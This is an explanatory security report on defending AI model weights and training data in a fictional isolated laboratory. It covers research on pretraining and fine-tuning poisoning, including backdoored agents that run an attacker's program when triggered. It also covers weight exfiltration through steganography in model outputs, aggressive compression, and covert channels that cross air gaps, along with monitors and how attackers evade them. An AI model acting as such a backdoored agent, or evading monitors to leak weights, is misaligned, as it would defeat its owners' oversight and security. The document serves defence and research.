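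The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200. The largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest, yet the attack needed no more poisoned documents. For a 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016 per cent of the training data.

In fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts an existing model, the number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the data. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to answer harmful requests when a trigger was present and to refuse them otherwise. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack's success.

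TrendAI cites the study as evidence that 250 documents can poison language models regardless of size, which is a broader claim than the results support. The fictional laboratory's trillion-parameter model is about 77 times as large as the largest model in the study. Gibberish is also a simple behaviour to teach. Anthropic, which ran the study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for more complex behaviours, such as writing insecure code. The researchers did not test whether the gibberish backdoor survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a separate experiment, further training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German.

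### Later experiments on poisoning

A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues tested a more dangerous behaviour in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), and put their models through the later training as well. They trained models with up to 4 billion parameters to work as agents that run commands on a computer. The backdoor made an agent download and run a program from the attacker's address. One trigger was any file path containing a particular company's name, which a user at that company might type without the attacker's help.

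When 0.1 per cent of the original training data was poisoned, this backdoor survived all later clean training. The largest model issued the harmful command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7 per cent of the test prompts. Hu and colleagues give 2,500 documents as 0.0005 per cent of their data, so 0.1 per cent would be about 500,000 documents, far more than 250. In a single training run with only 2,500 poisoned documents and a rarer trigger, the agent issued the command on 1.4 per cent of prompts. This result suggests that a small amount of poison can have some effect on a complex behaviour, but it is weak evidence that a few hundred documents would do so reliably.

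The most effective poisoned documents were probably also the hardest for a reviewer to spot, because they looked like ordinary technical prose. Hu and colleagues compared prose that merely stated the connection between the trigger and the command, such as a programmer's note about a routine repair, with imitation conversations in which an assistant responds to the trigger with the command. With the file-path trigger, the prose succeeded on 92.7 per cent of prompts and the conversations on 3.2 per cent.

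An attacker may need to poison very few examples to compromise fine-tuning. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes an experiment with 24,500 training examples, of which 4,500 taught the model to refuse harmful requests. It reports that poisoning 90 of the refusal examples, or 2 per cent, made the attack succeed on more than 90 per cent of prompts with the trigger. A careful reader might have caught these poisoned examples, because they visibly answered harmful requests.

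Sometimes people can't detect a hidden behaviour by reading the training data. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a model to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They kept only the numbers, so the 5,000 examples contained no German. A second copy of the original model, trained on these lists alone, never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 similar lists from the model without the German instruction, for users with other names or none. A copy trained on the mixture answered in German 72 per cent of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never when it did not.

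The researchers' explanation is that the poisoned lists always combine the same task with the same name, so they give the model little evidence that German goes with the name rather than the task. The clean lists show the same task without the name or the German, which makes the name the more likely cause. When the researchers removed the names from all the examples, the effect disappeared.

The experiments used small models and mostly fine-tuning. The number lists also work only if the model that wrote them and the model that learns from them start from the same weights, which an outsider may not have. But Clarke and colleagues found a similar effect with old and modern bird names, which does not require shared starting weights. A laboratory that tests each supplier's data separately, by training a small model on it, could therefore approve a batch that becomes harmful when mixed with the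 rest, so it should also test the mixture. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing anything that identifies the source, such as a distinctive template, before mixing the data, but they have not tested this defence.

### What the SL5 draft requires for data

Thiergart and colleagues require screening of everything an AI model might take in, including training sets, test questions, prompts, code, configuration files, images, audio and video. They treat poisoned data and hidden instructions as malicious code and ask for stricter thresholds for higher-risk material such as training data.

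The draft's detailed requirement calls for human review only of items that the automated detector flags or cannot process, although the introduction reads as if a person reviews all incoming data. The owner may review all of these items or only a sample large enough to check how well the detector works. If the detector passes a poisoned document, the draft does not require anyone to read it.

Thiergart and colleagues also state that the best available defences "are insufficient against sophisticated adversaries", and call for research into better ones. An owner can meet every screening requirement in the draft and still have no good evidence that screening would catch a state group's poisoned data. An assurance case should cite screening as a way to stop careless or less capable attackers, and rely on other controls against more capable ones.

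TrendAI also suggests giving more scrutiny to data from anonymous or newly created sources and planting canary records, which are known entries that reveal tampering if they change. Canaries may expose someone who changes existing entries, but not someone who only adds new documents.

### Screening a million documents

Suppose the fictional laboratory wants to bring in one million documents to train its next model, and an attacker has poisoned 250 of them. The detector catches 95 per cent of poisoned documents and also flags 1 per cent of clean ones. These figures are invented.

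| Detector's result | Poisoned | Clean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 238 | 9,998 | 10,236 |
| Passed | 12 | 989,752 | 989,764 |

Only about one flagged document in 43 is poisoned. Reviewing every flagged document at two minutes each would take one person about eight and a half working weeks, and the reviewer might well stop paying attention long before the end. The laboratory could discard everything flagged, since losing 1 per cent of its clean training data would do little harm. It should still have someone read a sample, because any poisoned documents found would show what to look for in earlier deliveries.

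The 12 documents that got through could still do harm. In the study by Souly and colleagues, 100 poisoned documents were too few, but that result was for one backdoor in models trained from scratch. Ninety poisoned examples were enough in the refusal experiment, and nobody has established a safe number for every behaviour and kind of training. The 989,752 clean documents offer little reassurance, because the number of poisoned documents seems to matter more than their share.

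The 95 per cent figure is also an average over the attacks used to test the detector. A state group that obtained a copy of the detector could rewrite its documents until they passed, and then all 250 might get through.

Even without a copy, the attacker could send more poisoned documents. If 5,000 of the million documents were poisoned, about 250 would pass. The total number flagged would rise to about 14,700, so staff should investigate any sudden increase. An attacker could avoid a sudden increase by putting 250 poisoned documents into every monthly delivery. If the laboratory kept adding the deliveries to the same training set, about 250 poisoned documents would have got through after 20 months, within the 24 months the director has to cover.

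Anthropic argues that poisoning somewhat favours the defender, because the attacker has to commit to the documents first and the defender can then inspect both the documents and the trained model. It also thinks attackers find it harder to get their material into a training set than to produce enough of it. Both points favour an isolated laboratory, because it can choose a few sources with a known history and keep a dated copy of every delivery.

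Hu and colleagues think it is more practical to check what an agent does than to guarantee clean data. They recommend limiting its permissions, running it in a confined environment and requiring a person to confirm risky commands. In the laboratory, a model with a backdoor might still try to run a harmful command on the management server, but the command would not run until a person had read it.

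## Limiting what can leave

An attacker who gets a program onto the laboratory's management server still has to send out the weights, and the file is large. The time to steal a secret is its size divided by the outbound rate, so the owner can slow the theft by limiting how fast data may leave.

At 1 megabyte a second, copying out the laboratory's 1-terabyte model takes 11.6 days. At 10 kilobytes a second, it takes about 3.2 years. To keep the whole model from leaving during a ten-year intrusion, roughly as long as Operation Highland may have lasted, the limit must stay below about 3.2 kilobytes a second. The director's claim that no more than 10 gigabytes would be lost in 24 months requires a stricter limit, averaging about 160 bytes a second.

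A limit on outgoing data is attractive because it works even if nobody notices the intruder. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) point out in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes, whatever the method of attack.

### Weight enclaves and their rate cap

In their SL5 draft, Thiergart and colleagues put the weights in "weight enclaves", separate subnetworks inside an air-gapped network. Only systems that have to read the weights directly, such as those that train or run the model, go in an enclave. Other research happens in the wider network. Each enclave occupies a single site, and no network link may join two enclaves directly.

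Hardware limits how fast data can leave an enclave. An intruder who took over a firewall could raise a limit set in its software, but could not make a slow physical link run faster. In the draft, this hardware limit is the last defense if monitoring and every other barrier fail. The draft leaves owners to calculate the limit from the size of the model and the attacker they expect.

The cap is practical only if the model is much larger than the outputs that need to leave. Thiergart and colleagues state this assumption and require other controls where it fails. To reduce what leaves, they suggest that the owner strip the model's intermediate reasoning from its answers, add up results inside the enclave, or send out only the plan of an experiment and have a weaker model outside carry it out.

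An isolated laboratory with a few dozen users should meet the assumption easily. A public service may not, because its customers can receive as much data in a day as the model contains. Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, a 2024 blog post, argues that even a public service might meet it. According to the post, a company that expected its best model to produce vastly more text than it was trained on would do better to spend more on training. Total output should therefore exceed the size of the weights by a few orders of magnitude at most, and compression could close much of the gap. The author, who disclaims security expertise, gave the idea about a 25 per cent chance of cheaply stopping all theft short of a physical break-in, and about a 60 per cent chance of being a useful line of defence. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* describes preliminary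 limits of this kind, which the company expects to tighten.

Compression has improved since that post. Rinberg and colleagues used a language model to compress chat text, then halved the compressed size by adapting the model to each subject. They also tested a method that sends out only ten bits per problem. A small model outside the boundary drafts an answer and generates ten yes-or-no questions about it, and the large model inside sends back one bit for each question. On problems that only the stronger models had solved, the small model then got 23 to 72 per cent right on the easier tests and 7 to 38 per cent on the harder ones. The ten bits explain only part of this result, because on the easier tests the small model did nearly as well when it answered its own questions.

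Training across several sites is much harder to fit under a cap. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) discusses a method designed to need little communication, which keeps traffic under 40 megabits (5 megabytes) a second. At 40 megabits a second, which is about 1,600 times the ten-year limit, an attacker could copy out the laboratory's model in 2.3 days. Under the SL5 draft, anything too big for the cap has to travel on encrypted physical media. Thiergart and colleagues concede that this may make distributed training infeasible. The only alternative they offer is speculative, with couriers carrying each day's updates between sites on drives.

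### Weights hidden in ordinary answers

If the model's answers are allowed out, an intruder can use them to steal data without a separate connection. A language model chooses each token from several plausible ones, so a compromised server can encode pieces of the weights in those choices while the text still reads normally. Hiding data inside innocent-looking data is called steganography.

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to detect model weights being smuggled out in a model's answers. The system logs each answer with the random seed that determined its token choices. A trusted server then regenerates a random sample of answers with the same seeds and compares the results. Even without an attack, repeated answers occasionally differ because of rounding in the calculations, so an attacker can avoid detection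 only by hiding data within those differences. On a model with 30 billion parameters, this left less than 0.5 per cent of the outgoing information available to the attacker. The researchers estimate that stealing a 1-terabyte model from a busy service would take more than 200 days with the check, compared with about one day without it.

That estimate assumes that the checking server and the log are both sound, and that the attacker has no other way to signal out.

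A patient attacker might still leak so little per answer that each one looks normal. To detect this, Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr built a monitor that accumulates evidence across answers (*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, 2026). Its score rises when suspicious mismatches occur more often than they did on honest traffic. The chance that it ever raises a false alarm is at most 1 per cent, however long it runs. This limit holds only while the prompts and the serving system stay similar to those used for calibration.

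When the attacker did not know the seeds, the monitor raised the alarm after a median of 6 to 14 answers on the four models tested. Attackers who knew the seeds could confine themselves to near-ties, where the outputs of uncompromised machines also differ. On one model, such an attacker leaked 0.03 bits per token for 250 answers without triggering an alarm.

Sending out the laboratory's whole model at 0.03 bits per token would take about 260 trillion tokens of output, or more than 700 years at a hypothetical billion tokens a day. Sending out a 256-bit encryption key would take about 8,400 tokens, the length of one long report.

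### When the file is smaller than it looks

The calculation is wrong if the thief can shrink the weights before sending them. Companies compress models to run them more cheaply, but they need the compressed version to work immediately. A thief can compress the weights much further and repair the damage later with extra training. Brown, Rivera and colleagues tested this in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) by replacing groups of weights with the nearest entry in a small codebook, then retraining the restored model.

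Brown and colleagues compressed a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 16 bits per parameter to 1.15, and its score on a general-knowledge exam fell only from 56.5 to 54.9 per cent. A 7-billion-parameter model's score fell further, from 70.5 to 48.5 per cent at about 1.5 bits, though it got only a twentieth as much retraining. They also suggest that a 70-billion-parameter model might compress to 0.1 bits per parameter, a 160-fold reduction. They based that figure on how closely the restored weights matched the originals and did not test whether the model could still do anything useful.

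The fictional laboratory stores its weights at 8 bits per parameter, so a thief would gain less from compression than these ratios suggest. At the supposed limit, under which taking the 8-bit weights would require ten years, a thief could extract a 1.15-bit version (144 gigabytes) in 1.4 years and a 0.1-bit version (12.5 gigabytes) in about 45 days. The 10 gigabytes that the director was willing to lose would probably still be useless as raw weights, but they would be four-fifths of a compressed model if the most extreme result, 0.1 bits, held up.

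A shorter theft also gives the defender fewer days to notice it. Brown and colleagues estimate how long it would take to steal a model the size of GPT-4 through a public service. They assume the attacker controls 200,000 accounts, can use a tenth of their text, and runs a 0.1 per cent risk of discovery each day. Stealing the uncompressed model would take 6,000 days, with about a 0.25 per cent chance of finishing undetected. Compressing it 32-fold would cut the time to 188 days and raise that chance to 83 per cent. If the service also sent each user half an hour of video a day, even the uncompressed model could be stolen in under four hours.

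Researchers tried three defences built into the weights themselves. Retraining a model to resist compression made it only 3 to 10 per cent harder to compress. Scrambling the weights regularly, so that pieces stolen on different days would not fit together, looked more promising, but an attacker could undo much of the scrambling. They had most success with a watermark, a hidden pattern that records when and where a copy was in use. It could help an owner trace a theft, but would not slow one down. The watermark survived further training, though they did not test it against someone trying to remove it.

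### Other ways round the cap

Limiting each exit separately does not cap the total that can leave. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues describe an attacker who compromises 10,000 servers and uses each to leak a ten-thousandth of the weights. Even five exits, each capped at 3.2 kilobytes a second, would cut the time needed to leak the weights from ten years to two. Redwood Research recommends bringing every cable through a single opening and measuring the traffic with several independent meters, preferably made from different hardware, so that one compromised meter cannot hide an upload.

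Data can still leave the fictional laboratory through the monitoring feed and the backup link. The diodes on these links do not limit how fast data leaves, so the director has to cap the links' combined rate.

The cap also does not apply to staff who carry data out. One 1-terabyte drive carried out each month averages 386 kilobytes a second, about 120 times the ten-year limit. Encryption protects a drive in transit only while the key stays secret, and a thief who has copied the drive needs only the 32-byte key to read it.

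An outsider needs only the model's answers to imitate it through distillation. At 3.2 kilobytes a second, about 200 gigabytes of text can leave in 24 months, and Rinberg and colleagues warn that the compression they developed for defenders would let an attacker fit more into the same space. Imitations usually fall well short of the original, as Brown and colleagues note, but they can still be valuable. *Frontier Model Extraction/Distillation* (2026), a draft internet standard, treats repeated detailed outputs and internal diagnostics as material to protect alongside the weight files. An owner can withhold those details, limit how many questions each user asks, and look for people who question the model far more systematically than their work requires.

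### Secrets too small for a rate cap

An outbound data cap low enough to hold back a trillion parameters hardly slows a small file. All the sizes below are invented except the key's.

| Secret | Time at 3.2 kilobytes a second | Time at 1 kilobit a second |
|---|---|---|
| 256-bit key | 0.01 seconds | 0.26 seconds |
| Ten-page description of a training method (30 kilobytes) | 9 seconds | 4 minutes |
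| Set of design files (100 megabytes) | 8.7 hours | 9.3 days |
| Compressed weights (144 gigabytes) | 1.4 years | 36 years |
| Full weights (1 terabyte) | 10 years | 254 years |

Keys are the easiest of these to protect, because a machine can use a key without letting anyone read it. The SL5 draft requires each accelerator in an enclave to keep its keys in a dedicated secure component that the host computer cannot access. An intruder on the host might still get the accelerator to use a key, but could not take the key and use it elsewhere.

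Designs and research insights need other measures because people have to read them. The owner can keep them off any machine that can send data out, and give each researcher only the documents for their own project. Restricting the format of outgoing data also helps, but an intruder can still hide information within the permitted format. Suppose a monitoring feed sends 1,000 temperature readings a minute, each to a tenth of a degree. An intruder who could choose one bit in each reading, perhaps by making the last digit odd or even, could send out a 256-bit key in about 15 seconds. Rounding to whole degrees removes that digit. The intruder could then falsify the whole degrees, but head office would be more likely to notice.

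The timing of messages can carry data too. If the feed sends a message whenever something changes, an intruder can vary the gaps between messages to represent ones and zeros. Sending a message of fixed length once a minute, whether or not anything has changed, leaves the intruder much less to vary, provided that hardware outside the intruder's control sets the timing.

### Radio, sound, heat and light

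A program on a machine with no outgoing connection can still send data out by making the machine emit a signal that a nearby receiver can detect. This is another kind of covert channel, a way of sending data through something not meant to carry it. *RAMBO* (2024) sorts covert channels that cross air gaps into acoustic, optical, thermal and electromagnetic ones. In the attack it describes, malware uses a computer's memory in patterns that produce radio waves, and a nearby receiver turns the waves back into data.

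Researchers have shown that many other parts can serve as transmitters. *Mind The Gap* (2024) lists demonstrations with screen brightness, keyboard lights, hard-drive noise and the magnetic field of a processor. *PIXHELL Attack* (2024) adds the sound a screen makes when it displays certain patterns. The four demonstrations below illustrate the range, and Mordechai Guri of Ben-Gurion University in Israel worked on all of them.

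| Demonstration | What carries the data | Highest reported rate | Reported range | Time for a 256-bit key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAMBO | Radio from memory chips | 1,000 bits a second | 3 metres, or 7 at lower rates | 0.26 seconds |
| PowerHammer | Current in the mains cable | 1,000 bits a second | A tap on the cable feeding the computer | 0.26 seconds |
| Fansmitter | Fan noise | 900 bits an hour | 8 metres | 17 minutes |
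| BitWhisper | Heat | 8 bits an hour | 40 centimetres | 32 hours |

None of these methods would be practical for stealing a large model. At RAMBO's top rate, sending the laboratory's weights would take about 254 years, and the receiver would have to stay within three metres throughout. The risk is to keys and short documents. Even to steal those, the attacker must first get malware onto the machine. The rates come from tests in which researchers controlled both the sending machine and the receiver, so a noisy server hall would probably reduce them.

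There is no well-documented public case of malware turning a computer's own fans, lights or memory into a transmitter during a real intrusion. All 17 malware frameworks in ESET's review relied on USB drives. These findings are weak evidence that states never use such channels, because the signals leave few traces and investigators rarely look for them. But an attacker who can place a receiver a few metres away can often get a drive into the building too, which is simpler.

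*The New York Times* reported in 2014 that the NSA had, since at least 2008, collected data from offline computers through tiny radio transmitters hidden in USB plugs or circuit boards. Spies listened to the unintended emissions of cipher machines long before anyone wrote malware that makes computers emit signals deliberately. The US government calls the study and control of unintended emissions TEMPEST.

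The SL5 draft applies TEMPEST protections to the whole secure area, including radio shielding and conditioning of the power supply, and adds shielded enclosures for the racks that process protected models. Every 20 decibels of shielding cuts the strength of a radio field to a tenth, which in open space also cuts the range to about a tenth. A signal readable at 7 metres would then be readable at about 70 centimetres.

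Thiergart and colleagues have not decided whether to shield the racks to the NSA's full specification or a reduced one, or how far to isolate the power, cooling and fire-suppression systems that secure areas share. Shared systems matter because a metal enclosure does little to stop a signal in a mains cable, and a gap for cooling air can let sound out. Their draft therefore also bans wireless devices, cameras and microphones from the secure area, which removes the most convenient receivers.

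### The laboratory's limit

In this invented example, the monitoring feed sends 1,000 readings of 4 bytes each once a minute, or about 67 bytes a second. The backup link sends 2 megabytes of settings each night, an average of 23 bytes a second. The director installs hardware that limits the two links to a combined 100 bytes a second.

An intruder who took over both links for 24 months could remove 6.3 gigabytes. That is less than the 10 gigabytes the director was willing to lose, and about half of a model compressed to 0.1 bits per parameter. Stealing the whole compressed model would take about four years, by which time the weights should have lost most of their value.

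A covert channel running at 1 kilobit a second could remove another 7.9 gigabytes in the same 24 months. The total would be 14.2 gigabytes, more than the director's limit and enough for the whole compressed model. An attacker is unlikely to keep a receiver within three metres of the cluster for two years unless it is hidden in equipment that belongs there. The director decides to shield the racks, ban phones from the room, and have every new cable, sensor and power unit inspected before it is installed.

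## Checking the machines inside and removing an intruder

Controls on what enters and leaves a network cannot show whether an intruder is already inside. An owner could have each machine report which software it is running, but an intruder who controls the machine can falsify the report. In Operation Highland, the altered login programs worked normally for legitimate users, and Clubic reports that the intruders operated for nearly ten years without setting off an alert.

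The owner therefore needs a reference that the intruder could not have changed, such as a list of the correct software, kept on a separate system. The program that compares the machines' software with the reference also has to be out of the intruder's reach, because an intruder could hide changes by altering either one.

### Measured start-up and attestation

A computer starts in stages. Firmware loads a small program, which loads the core of the operating system, which loads everything else. In a measured start-up, each stage computes the hash of the next one before running it and sends that hash to a security chip. The chip combines the new hash with the value it already holds, and keeps the hash of the two together:

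new value = hash(old value followed by hash of the next stage)

The chip receives a program's hash before the program runs, so an altered program cannot prevent the change from being recorded. It also cannot restore the correct value afterwards, because the chip does not let software set the value directly. Both protections depend on the first stage, which nothing measures, so manufacturers build that stage into the hardware.

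For attestation, a separate machine called the verifier sends a new random number. The chip signs that number together with its final value, using a key it never releases. The random number prevents an intruder from replaying a report the machine produced before the break-in. The verifier checks the signature and compares the value with the reference for approved firmware and software.

In their SL5 draft, Thiergart and colleagues require attestation for every accelerator in a weight enclave. Accelerators that work together must also verify each other before exchanging data, without relying on the host computers. They also ask for continuous checks and a tamper-evident log of the results. One way to build such a log is to include the hash of each entry in the next one. Editing an old entry then breaks the chain, as long as someone keeps the latest hash elsewhere.

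A start-up measurement does not cover what happens to a program once it is running, and many systems stop measuring once the core of the operating system has loaded. Highland's altered login programs were ordinary files that a server loads later, so a check that stops at that point would have missed them. An owner can extend the measurements to every program file, but must then update the reference list with every patch.

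### Attestation without an outside service

NVIDIA's *Architecture Overview* describes three online attestation services that the company runs. One supplies signed reference values, another compares them with an accelerator's report, and the third checks whether the certificate behind the reference values is still valid. According to NVIDIA's *GPU Claims*, the result includes an overall pass or fail and details such as a certificate's expiry date and any reason for revoking it.

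An isolated cluster cannot reach these services, and a "local" verifier may not solve the problem. The verifier described in NVIDIA's *Attestation using Local Verifier* makes the comparison on the owner's machine but still gets the reference values and revocation data from NVIDIA. Intel describes the same dependency in the local NVIDIA verifier for its attestation service, Trust Authority. Without a connection, the verifier cannot get the revocation data, and the check can fail even when the accelerator is sound.

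NVIDIA's *Customer-Managed Attestation* describes Trust Outpost, a product for this situation that runs on the owner's site and keeps copies of the reference and revocation data. Customers need an agreement with NVIDIA to use it, so an owner should arrange one before buying the accelerators.

The owner also has to decide how old the copied revocation data may be. The fictional laboratory gets deliveries once a month. If its verifier rejected data more than two weeks old, every accelerator would fail the check for about half of each month. A 45-day limit would avoid this, but the laboratory might then trust a revoked certificate for up to 45 days.

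### Gaps in current accelerators

Confidential computing can now protect a model while it runs on an accelerator by keeping data in an area that the host computer's operating system cannot read. The technique was first available on CPUs, and *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) describes how NVIDIA extended it to accelerators with its Hopper chips.

The SL5 draft requires an accelerator to control its own protected memory, even when an intruder has taken over the host. NVIDIA's Blackwell chips do not meet this requirement. Thiergart and colleagues note that Blackwell's memory isolation and code verification depend on a protected environment in the host's processor. Intel's documentation supports this, describing that environment as establishing trust in the accelerator and managing the data that flows between the processor and the accelerator. A flaw in the processor could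 therefore expose a model even if the accelerator itself has no flaw.

Commercial designs also do not cover physical attacks. The manufacturer does not claim to protect against someone who can open the rack and attach a probe, so the owner has to rely on locks and escorts.

The links between accelerators matter because a large model runs on many chips at once. NVIDIA's August 2025 release notes listed confidential computing for Blackwell with only one accelerator at a time (NVIDIA, 2025). Hopper had an eight-accelerator mode, but Super Protocol (2026), a technology vendor, describes the traffic between chips in that mode as unencrypted. It says a newer Blackwell mode encrypts this traffic. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* claims that the Vera Rubin NVL72 system protects 72 accelerators, 36 processors and the links between them as a single unit.

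This gap therefore seems to be closing, at least for buyers of new equipment, but the evidence comes from vendors and is hard for outsiders to check. The conference slides for *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a security analysis of NVIDIA's design, show that the processor encrypts the contents of the commands it sends to the accelerator but not the data describing the queue that holds them. The researchers call the technology a major step forward but found that NVIDIA's proprietary components still hinder security analysis.

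Attestation also does not prevent an intruder from misusing approved software. An intruder on the host might combine several permitted operations to copy data out. Thiergart and colleagues suggest two defences. The accelerator's firmware could accept operations only in an approved order, as in the research design Ascend-CC. Alternatively, the owner could merge many small operations into a few large ones and verify that these cannot leak data, separately or together. The second defence does not require the manufacturer's help but may take more programming.

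This kind of protection is useful only if researchers leave it on. NVIDIA measured little loss of speed on Blackwell when running the language model Qwen 3.5, but that test did not cover training. According to NVIDIA's operations guide, some features of its programming tools do not work in protected mode. An owner should therefore try the laboratory's own software in protected mode before promising in an assurance case to use that mode.

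### Comparing files with trusted copies

Because start-up measurements may not cover login programs, the owner has to check those files separately. Staff get clean copies of every version in use from the software's makers and bring them in through the staging area. They compute a hash of each copy and store the hashes on a machine with no connection to the cluster.

Next, they shut down the machine they want to check and start it from a trusted, read-only disc, or move its drive to another computer. Otherwise, an altered operating system could show the checking program a clean file and run a different one. Staff then compute the hashes of the files on the drive and investigate every difference. Some will have innocent causes, such as a patch that nobody recorded.

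The Hacker News recommends comparing login software with the maker's version because no alert will reveal the change. This comparison can also detect new malware. A list of known malicious files would have needed an entry for each of Highland's nine altered PAM modules, but all nine would have differed from the maker's version. Checking file dates can't replace the comparison, because Velvet Ant forged some of the dates.

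The clean copies must come from the makers. If the owner of Highland's network had made a reference list from its own servers in 2020, it might have recorded altered programs as correct. Lists of approved keys differ on every server, so staff can't check them against the makers' copies and have to match each key to a person who still needs it. Staff also have to check settings because, according to Mitchell, one of the altered OpenSSH programs could disable SELinux, a Linux feature that restricts what programs may do.

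Firmware is harder to examine. Disks, network cards and the small controllers that manage servers each have their own, and an intruder who has changed it may be able to make it return a clean copy when someone reads it through the running machine. A technician can sometimes read the memory chip directly with a separate device. Otherwise the owner has to rely on attestation or replace the part.

### Logs that an intruder cannot erase

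Intruders often interfere with logs. The Hacker News' *China-Linked Fire Ant Hijacks Cisco Routers to Steal Credentials* (2026) describes a group that took over routers and the servers that check administrators' logins to them. The group captured traffic, collected passwords and suppressed the logs that defenders rely on.

A machine inside the network can instead send each log entry through a diode to separate storage as soon as the entry is written. An intruder who later takes over the machine can stop it from sending new entries or make it send false ones, but cannot delete the old ones through the diode. Numbering the entries reveals any gaps, and the storage system should raise an alarm when a machine stops sending entries.

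The fictional laboratory has to store its logs on site. If its cluster has 200 machines that each write 500 megabytes of logs a day, together they produce more than a megabyte a second, over 10,000 times the laboratory's outbound limit of 100 bytes a second. The storage drives must also never leave the building, because an intruder could hide pieces of the weights in log entries.

The owner should keep logs for much longer than 90 days, which *M-Trends 2026*, Mandiant's annual report, describes as the standard period (Kutscher, 2026). Intruders who used a backdoor called BRICKSTORM stayed for nearly 400 days, so a victim with 90 days of logs would have had no record of roughly the first 310. Keeping the laboratory's logs for the full 24 months of the director's claim would take about 73 terabytes, which would fit on four 20-terabyte drives.

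Logs might not have revealed Highland's intruders, whose altered programs produced no suspicious entries. But logs would still have helped investigators work out when an intruder arrived and which machines it used. An AI laboratory needs this information to decide what to keep.

### Planning a hunt

A hunt is a search for intruders begun without waiting for an alarm. Kutscher's figures show why an owner might need one. The median dwell time, which is how long an intruder is present before being detected, was 14 days in Mandiant's 2025 investigations, up from 11 the year before. For espionage it was 122 days, as Centrum.cz reported, and it was the same for North Korean IT workers, who get jobs at foreign companies under false identities. Mandiant attributes most of the overall rise to long operations of these two kinds.

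Victims found the first evidence themselves in 52 per cent of the investigations and learned of the intrusion from others in the rest. The owner of an isolated network can expect less outside help, because security companies and police see little of its traffic.

Hunters start with what the chosen attacker would probably do. At an AI laboratory, the attacker might alter the login software, copy the weights to an unusual place and send them out slowly. The hunters write down which traces each step would leave, where to look for them and what innocent causes they could have. Sygnia, quoted by Help Net Security, advises looking for what is "inconsistent, unexpected, or unjustified in this environment" as well as for known malware. An example would be an approved key that belongs to nobody on the staff list.

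The hunters should plan and analyse on computers that have never been connected to the network. Highland's altered programs recorded the commands administrators typed, so the intruders could have followed a hunt that administrators ran from servers running those programs. The hunters also need to agree in advance not to delete the first suspicious file they find, because deleting it would warn the intruder before the hunters had found the rest.

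A much larger, well-documented operation began in Singapore in March 2025, when authorities started hunting for UNC3886, a suspected Chinese espionage group that had broken into the country's four main telecoms companies. The operation lasted eleven months and involved more than 100 defenders, according to Computer Weekly's *Singapore mounts largest ever cyber operation to oust APT actor*.

The Straits Times' *S’pore mounts largest cybersecurity op against UNC3886, more than 100 cyberdefenders activated* reports that the hunters needed months to prepare and study the networks. One team imitated UNC3886's methods, including the deletion of logs, while another tried to detect it. They corrected the weaknesses they found and tried again. The telecoms networks were not isolated, but this kind of rehearsal would also be useful on isolated networks because it shows what a hunt can miss.

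The fictional laboratory can do something similar more cheaply. A colleague plants 20 harmless traces, such as a changed login program on a test server, and the hunters find 12, which suggests a detection rate of 60 per cent. With so few traces, the true rate could plausibly be between 36 and 81 per cent. A state group may also hide its traces better than the colleague did.

### What an empty result means

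A hunt that finds nothing makes an intrusion less likely, but how much less depends on how good the hunt was. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 networks like the laboratory's have an intruder, and that a hunt detects 60 per cent of them with no false alarms. The hunt finds nothing on the 900 clean networks and on 40 with an intruder. A network where the hunt finds nothing therefore has a 40 in 940, or 4.3 per cent, chance of having an intruder.

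If altered login software cuts the detection rate to 20 per cent, the hunt misses 80 intruders. The remaining chance of an intruder is 80 in 980, or 8.2 per cent, only slightly below the 10 per cent the owner started with. The table shows the results for other invented detection rates and starting chances.

| Share of intruders the hunt finds | Chance left, starting from 10 per cent | Chance left, starting from 50 per cent |
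|---|---|---|
| 20 per cent | 8.2 per cent | 44 per cent |
| 60 per cent | 4.3 per cent | 29 per cent |
| 90 per cent | 1.1 per cent | 9 per cent |

A second hunt that also finds 60 per cent of intruders would reduce the 4.3 per cent to 1.7 per cent, but only if it were independent of the first. Hunters who use the same tools again will mostly miss the same intruders, so a better second hunt would use a different method, such as reading the drives with the machines switched off.

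How often to hunt also depends on the detection rate. If the laboratory hunts every six months, an intruder who arrives at a random time waits three months on average for the first hunt. If each hunt has a 60 per cent chance of finding the intruder, the average time to discovery is seven months. At 20 per cent, it is 27 months, longer than the 24 months the director has to cover. Both averages assume that the hunts are independent, so the real times would probably be longer.

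If an assurance case cites a hunt that found no intruder, it should state what the hunters looked for, which machines they covered and how they tested their detection rate. Without a detection rate, a reader cannot tell whether finding nothing is good evidence that no intruder was there.

### How Sygnia removed Highland's intruders

Velvet Ant had three independent ways to log in to the servers on Highland's isolated network: the altered PAM modules, the altered OpenSSH programs and its own approved keys. Help Net Security notes that removing one or two of them would not have been enough.

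Replacing the login software risked locking out the administrators, who used it to reach the servers. A wrong package or a missing component could also have stopped whatever the servers were running. Logging in at the machine itself might have failed too, since PAM usually also checks those logins. An owner should therefore have a trusted start-up disc ready, so that an administrator can repair the files without logging in to the damaged system.

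Because the network was isolated, the team could not download clean packages or missing components. The servers also ran several kinds and versions of Linux, and each needed matching replacements.

Sygnia's team built a laboratory replica of the infrastructure and tested every recovery step on it offline, according to Centrum.cz. Before changing anything, the team recorded how each real machine was set up and prepared ways to reverse the change if something failed. Mitchell reports that after each replacement, the team immediately checked that remote access and logins still worked.

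Sygnia's Chen Tiktin told Muncaster that deleting first and checking later is not enough when an attacker controls the login software. He recommends regularly making offline copies of critical networks and testing that the copies can be restored.

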